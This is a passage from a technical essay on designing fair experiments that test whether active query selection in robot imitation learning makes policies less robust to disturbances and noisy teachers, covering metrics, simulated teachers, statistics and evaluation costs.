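which is 0.02 − 0.10 = −0.08 here. A negative Δ is the weak form of the trade-off. The strong form is a reversal, where G itself falls below zero, as it would if the active policy scored 0.55 on the shaking table. Uy used a difference-in-differences to compare two kinds of label noise in classifiers. Here it compares disturbed with clean conditions.

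Δ can be negative just because one policy had a higher success rate before the shaking. If shaking turned a quarter of each policy's successes into failures, the rates would be 0.60 and 0.525 and Δ would be −0.025, although both policies lost the same proportion of their successes. If the shaking were so violent that both policies always failed, Δ would be −0.10, worse than in the example, whatever the policies had learned. A report should therefore give all four success rates along with Δ.

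### Three fair comparisons

Giving both learners the same number of queries shows what each would give a user with a fixed query budget. Gao and colleagues treat who controls the robot during data collection, when to query, and how to weight the samples as separate choices, so a test of query rules should vary only the timing of queries and keep everything else equal.

Under many rules, the learner queries when a score crosses a threshold, so the threshold determines how quickly it uses up its queries. Firouzkouhi and colleagues describe two ways to compare such rules. The first fixes the number of queries and compares rewards, and the second fixes the amount of interaction and compares both queries and rewards. Only the first gives a value of G at a given n.

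The comparison also depends on the unit used to match the methods. Wang and Kantor gave their methods equal numbers of expert interventions, but one intervention can contain many more labels than another. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) allowed 4,000 simulated episodes both with and without interaction, but interaction more than doubled the training time with one of the teachers.

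At 200 queries, the active policy does better on the steady table, so its success rate has further to fall when the table shakes. To compare the policies at equal clean performance, the experimenter can let the random learner continue until it also reaches 0.80 on the steady table. Suppose that takes 320 queries, and its policy then scores 0.68 on the shaking table. The active learner used 120 fewer queries, but its policy scores 8 points lower under disturbance. This comparison cannot show whether that gap comes from the states the active learner chose or from its having fewer labels.

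The same learning curves show how many queries the active learner saves under disturbance. If the random learner needs 215 queries to reach 0.60 on the shaking table and the active learner needs 200, choosing queries saves only 15. Confirming the match with new test episodes is a useful precaution, because a policy picked for scoring 0.80 may have reached that score by luck.

Uy's matching procedure, applied to policies, would separate the effect of collecting more wrong answers from the effect of where those answers occur. The active learner trains twice, once with a teacher who errs mostly in hard states and once with uniform noise, set so that the learner receives the same share of wrong answers in both runs.

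Uy matched only the final share, but for policies it would be better to match it in every round, because early mistakes affect which states the robot visits next. Two learners with the same final share can therefore have had quite different training.

### Teachers and disturbances to combine

The simulated teachers should each have one fault at a time, like those in B-Pref.

| Teacher | How to simulate it | What it tests |
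|---|---|---|
| Correct | Always gives the right action | Learning without errors |
| Uniform noise | Errs with the same probability on every query | The effect of errors that are unrelated to the state |
| Hard-state noise | Errs more often in states far from its own path | Whether seeking unfamiliar states backfires |
| Persistent noise | Gives the same wrong answer throughout a region | Whether the learner copes when repeated queries and neighboring labels don't help |
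| Adversarial | Sees each query and falsifies a limited number of answers | The damage from well-placed lies |

The noisy teachers should have the same average error rate on a common set of states, and the adversary should falsify a matching number of answers. The learners may still collect different shares of wrong answers, which is part of what the experiment measures.

The way a test defines hard states can determine its result in advance. If hard states are those where the two best actions earn nearly the same reward, wrong answers there will, by definition, reduce the reward very little. If they are the states where the learner is uncertain, the errors will occur wherever the active learner chooses to query, as they did in the simulations by Ahadi and colleagues. Defining hard states by their distance from the teacher's own path largely avoids both problems, and Hoque and colleagues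 expect people to be less reliable farther from that path.

Much of the software for creating the disturbances already exists. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 60 simulated tasks with modules that alter what a policy observes, the action it sends, or the environment. The changes can be random or adversarial and can occur at every step, once per episode or at other intervals. Changes to the environment include a different robot body, such as a torso length of 0.5 instead of 0.3, or a different workspace. Not every task supports every type of disturbance. The benchmark is for reinforcement learning, so an experimenter would have to add the teacher and the query rules. The test should also vary the starting states, for example by placing the mug where no training episode began.

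The test should apply each kind of disturbance at several sizes. A reasonable range runs from a size that barely affects the random learner's policy to one that halves its success rate. Worst-case disturbances must be small enough that the policies still succeed sometimes, since the camera patterns that Kalra and colleagues computed cut average success by at least 65 percent.

The experimenter should search for each policy's worst case separately, with equal effort, and then measure the success rate there on new episodes. New episodes are needed because the lowest rate found in the search may be low by chance. If a policy succeeds 60 percent of the time at each of 20 friction settings, and the experimenter tries each setting 25 times, the lowest of the 20 observed rates will typically be about 42 percent.

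### Why the settings can decide the result

A network trained until it fits every label exactly may do well with a correct teacher and badly when a fifth of the answers are wrong. If the experimenter chooses the training length with the correct teacher and keeps it for the others, a poor result may be due to the training length and not the query rule. Uy avoided this by retuning the strength of regularization, a penalty that keeps a model simple, at every budget and separately for each query rule, using only the labels acquired by then. Policy experiments could do the same for each teacher, as long as the disturbed tests are not used for tuning.

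Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, measured how strongly experimental settings affect active learning results for classifiers. They set up more than 4.6 million experiments, combining 92 data sets, 28 implementations of query rules, three kinds of classifier, six batch sizes and 100 starting conditions. They then compared the rankings of query rules from random subsets of the experiments with the ranking from the full set. Subsets of fewer than about 2,000 experiments often gave contradictory rankings, while those of 4,000 or more almost always agreed well with the full set.

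The results also depended on the software used. Two implementations of QUIRE, one of the query rules, produced results with a correlation of only 0.445. Overall, only rules based on the margin between the most probable classes beat random sampling. On most data sets the rules differed by less than 1 percent, so a small study could easily rank one rule first by chance.

The figure of 4,000 applies to ranking many rules on classification tasks with correct labels. Nobody knows the corresponding number for two rules that train a policy. But the study suggests varying the settings that nobody tunes, which is an easy precaution. When Gonsior and colleagues fixed the batch size or the kind of classifier, even large subsets never reached a 95 percent correlation with the full results. A policy experiment could randomly draw the batch size, network size and number of initial demonstrations for each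 pair of runs, and give both learners the same draw.

### Pairs of runs and whole learning curves

Both learners in a pair should also start with the same demonstrations and initial network weights and be tested on the same episodes. Pairing removes some of the random variation from the comparison, though the runs diverge once the learners choose different queries.

The experimenter should test the policies at several budgets, because an advantage at 50 queries may disappear by 800. Gonsior and colleagues recommend averaging over all rounds instead of using only the last one. The experimenter should also show the curve, since an early loss and a later gain can cancel out in the average.

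Each pair of training runs counts as one observation, however many test episodes it includes. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, makes a similar point about robots that do several jobs in a row without a reset. Each job depends on the state left by earlier jobs, so treating them as independent would understate the uncertainty.

In the mug example, the test episodes alone would give Δ for one pair a standard deviation of about 0.065 with 200 episodes per condition, or about 0.18 with 25. If differences between training runs raise the 200-episode figure to 0.12, ten pairs with an average Δ of −0.08 give a 95 percent interval from about −0.17 to just above zero. With thirty pairs and the same average, the interval narrows to between −0.125 and −0.035, which is enough to confirm the weak form. Treating those 30 pairs as 6,000 independent episodes would make the interval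 little more than half as wide as it should be.

Averages can also hide rare collapses. Suppose one query rule has a success rate of 0.70 in all ten runs, and another has 0.80 in nine runs and zero in the tenth. The second rule has the higher mean, 0.72, even though one of its ten policies always fails. The interquartile mean, which Lee and colleagues report over ten runs, drops the lowest and highest quarters, so the second rule would score 0.80. Outcomes like this are common enough that *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (Anwar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) models continuous robot scores with two peaks, one for catastrophic failure and one for everything else.

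A study should therefore report the share of runs that collapse, using a definition of collapse fixed beforehand. Thirty runs is a small sample for estimating this share. Even if the true collapse rate is 10 percent, a set of 30 runs has about a 4 percent chance of including no collapses.

### A minimal design

The experimenter can test the same policy under every disturbance, so disturbances at test time require no extra training. Comparing two query rules with a correct teacher and 30 pairs of runs therefore takes only 60 training runs, which is enough for a first answer about robustness to disturbance on one task.

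Adding the four faulty teachers raises the number of runs to 2 × 5 × 30 = 300. Another 30 runs of the active learner, with uniform noise matched to its exposure to hard-state errors, bring the total to 330. Comparing the learners at equal clean performance requires longer runs of the random learner, but no additional runs.

If each run saves its policy at five budgets, there are 1,650 policies to test. Each policy needs 13 tests, one for each of four kinds of disturbance at three sizes and one for the clean condition. At 200 episodes per test, that is about 4.3 million simulated episodes. If an episode takes a second, the tests take about 12 hours on 100 processors, not counting the searches for worst cases. Adding a second task doubles the total computing time.

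Five teachers and 12 disturbed conditions give 60 values of Δ at each budget, and about three would look significant by chance even if no trade-off existed. The experimenter should name one main comparison in advance and correct the others for multiple comparisons. Uy fixed the hypotheses and analysis before seeing any results but recorded them only in Uy's own repository, and says public registration would have been stronger.

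An interval for Δ entirely below zero supports the weak form, and an interval for G entirely below zero supports the strong form. Refuting the trade-off takes more data than confirming a large one. An interval that includes zero may only mean there were too few runs, so the experimenter has to state how much shrinkage would matter and then rule out shrinkage that large. In the mug example, ruling out a Δ of −0.03 would take more than 60 pairs, even if the estimate were exactly zero.

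### Choosing the tests as well as the queries

A policy can be tested millions of times in simulation, but far fewer times on a real robot. For *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), Liao, Cui and colleagues ran 2,331 trials with a robot arm on three tasks, varying the object's position, the table's height and the camera's viewpoint. The trials took about a minute each, or roughly 39 hours in total.

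Liao and colleagues used the results to study active evaluation, which chooses test conditions much as an active learner chooses queries. After 30 random trials, a statistical model predicts the robot's score in every condition, and the method runs the next trial in the condition that should reduce the model's uncertainty most. In replays of the recorded trials, this typically matched the accuracy of 100 random trials with 20 to 40 fewer. They still call random testing a strong baseline.

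Their method estimates the performance of one policy rather than comparing two. Estimates of Δ should come from testing both policies under the same conditions, chosen without favoring either. If the conditions were chosen to expose the active policy's failures and then reused for the random policy, the active policy would look worse than it is.

In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in ranking game-playing programs and simulated agents. A method that concentrates on the tasks where agents score worst produced some of the least accurate rankings. Averaging scores over random tasks was among the best methods on artificial data but the worst of 16 methods on Atari games. Lanctot and colleagues advise caution in combining scores across tasks, which is a reason to calculate Δ for each task before averaging.

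Active evaluation may also miss collapses. Anwar and colleagues chose which policy to test on which task, accounting for the effort of changing the setup. Their method estimated average performance with less effort than random testing, but it was only marginally better at estimating the full range of outcomes. They say that finding the worst tasks would need a different strategy. Failures also don't reliably show where to query next. When Liao and colleagues collected extra demonstrations, those from the worst-scoring conditions were no more useful than those from other conditions.

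Another way to save trials is to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, compare two policies with a running total that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, they multiply it by

$$1 + \xi\,(r_1 - r_0),$$

where r₁ and r₀ are the two policies' scores between 0 and 1, and ξ is a weight, also between 0 and 1, set before the trials. If policy 1 is no better, the total does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent. The evaluator can therefore check after every pair and stop at 20. This needed up to 70 percent fewer trials than standard tests of fixed size, a large saving in a field where hardware comparisons often have only 10 to 60 trials.

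The method suits a test for reversal between two trained policies, with the random learner's policy as policy 1. Drawing a conclusion about the query rules requires a new pair of training runs at each step, which may eliminate the saving. A version of the test for Δ has to use smaller weights because Δ can range from −2 to 2. By a rough calculation, this version would need about 80 pairs to detect the −0.08 in the mug example, while a test of fixed size would probably detect it with 30.

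### Programs and people as teachers

A simulated teacher is easy to query and its errors are known, but it can affect the results in ways unrelated to the query rule. *Learning from an Imitable Teacher* (2026) describes a competition entry in which policies learned from a program with access to the simulator's exact state. Making that program's behavior easier to imitate raised success on one task from 0.44 to 0.88. A query rule could easily have a smaller effect, so every learner in the comparison needs the same teacher.

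The teacher must also be able to give correct actions in any state the learner's policy reaches. Wang and Kantor built their own simulator because existing benchmarks lacked either a teacher that could correct the robot from any state or enough clutter to expose compounding errors. If the supposedly correct teacher is itself a trained policy, it may give poor corrections in unusual states, which would add unintended hard-state noise to the baseline. Before comparing query rules, the experimenter should start the teacher in such states and check that it can finish the task.

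People make more realistic mistakes, but Luijkx and colleagues call human teaching effort a significant bottleneck, and Lee and colleagues consider real human input prohibitive for a benchmark. The 60-run version of the design, with 200 queries per run, needs 12,000 answers. Teachers in the ASkDAgger experiment took seven seconds to enter an action, and at that rate the answers would take 23 hours. If the robot also has to carry out each action, at 40 seconds per cycle, the total is 133 hours.

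A cheaper plan would use people to calibrate the simulated teacher. People could answer a few hundred queries from each learner, in mixed order and without knowing which learner each query came from. Where the right action is known, their answers would show how often they err, in which states, and whether they repeat the same mistake. The experimenter could reproduce those error patterns in the simulated teacher for the 330 runs, then repeat only the main comparison with people.
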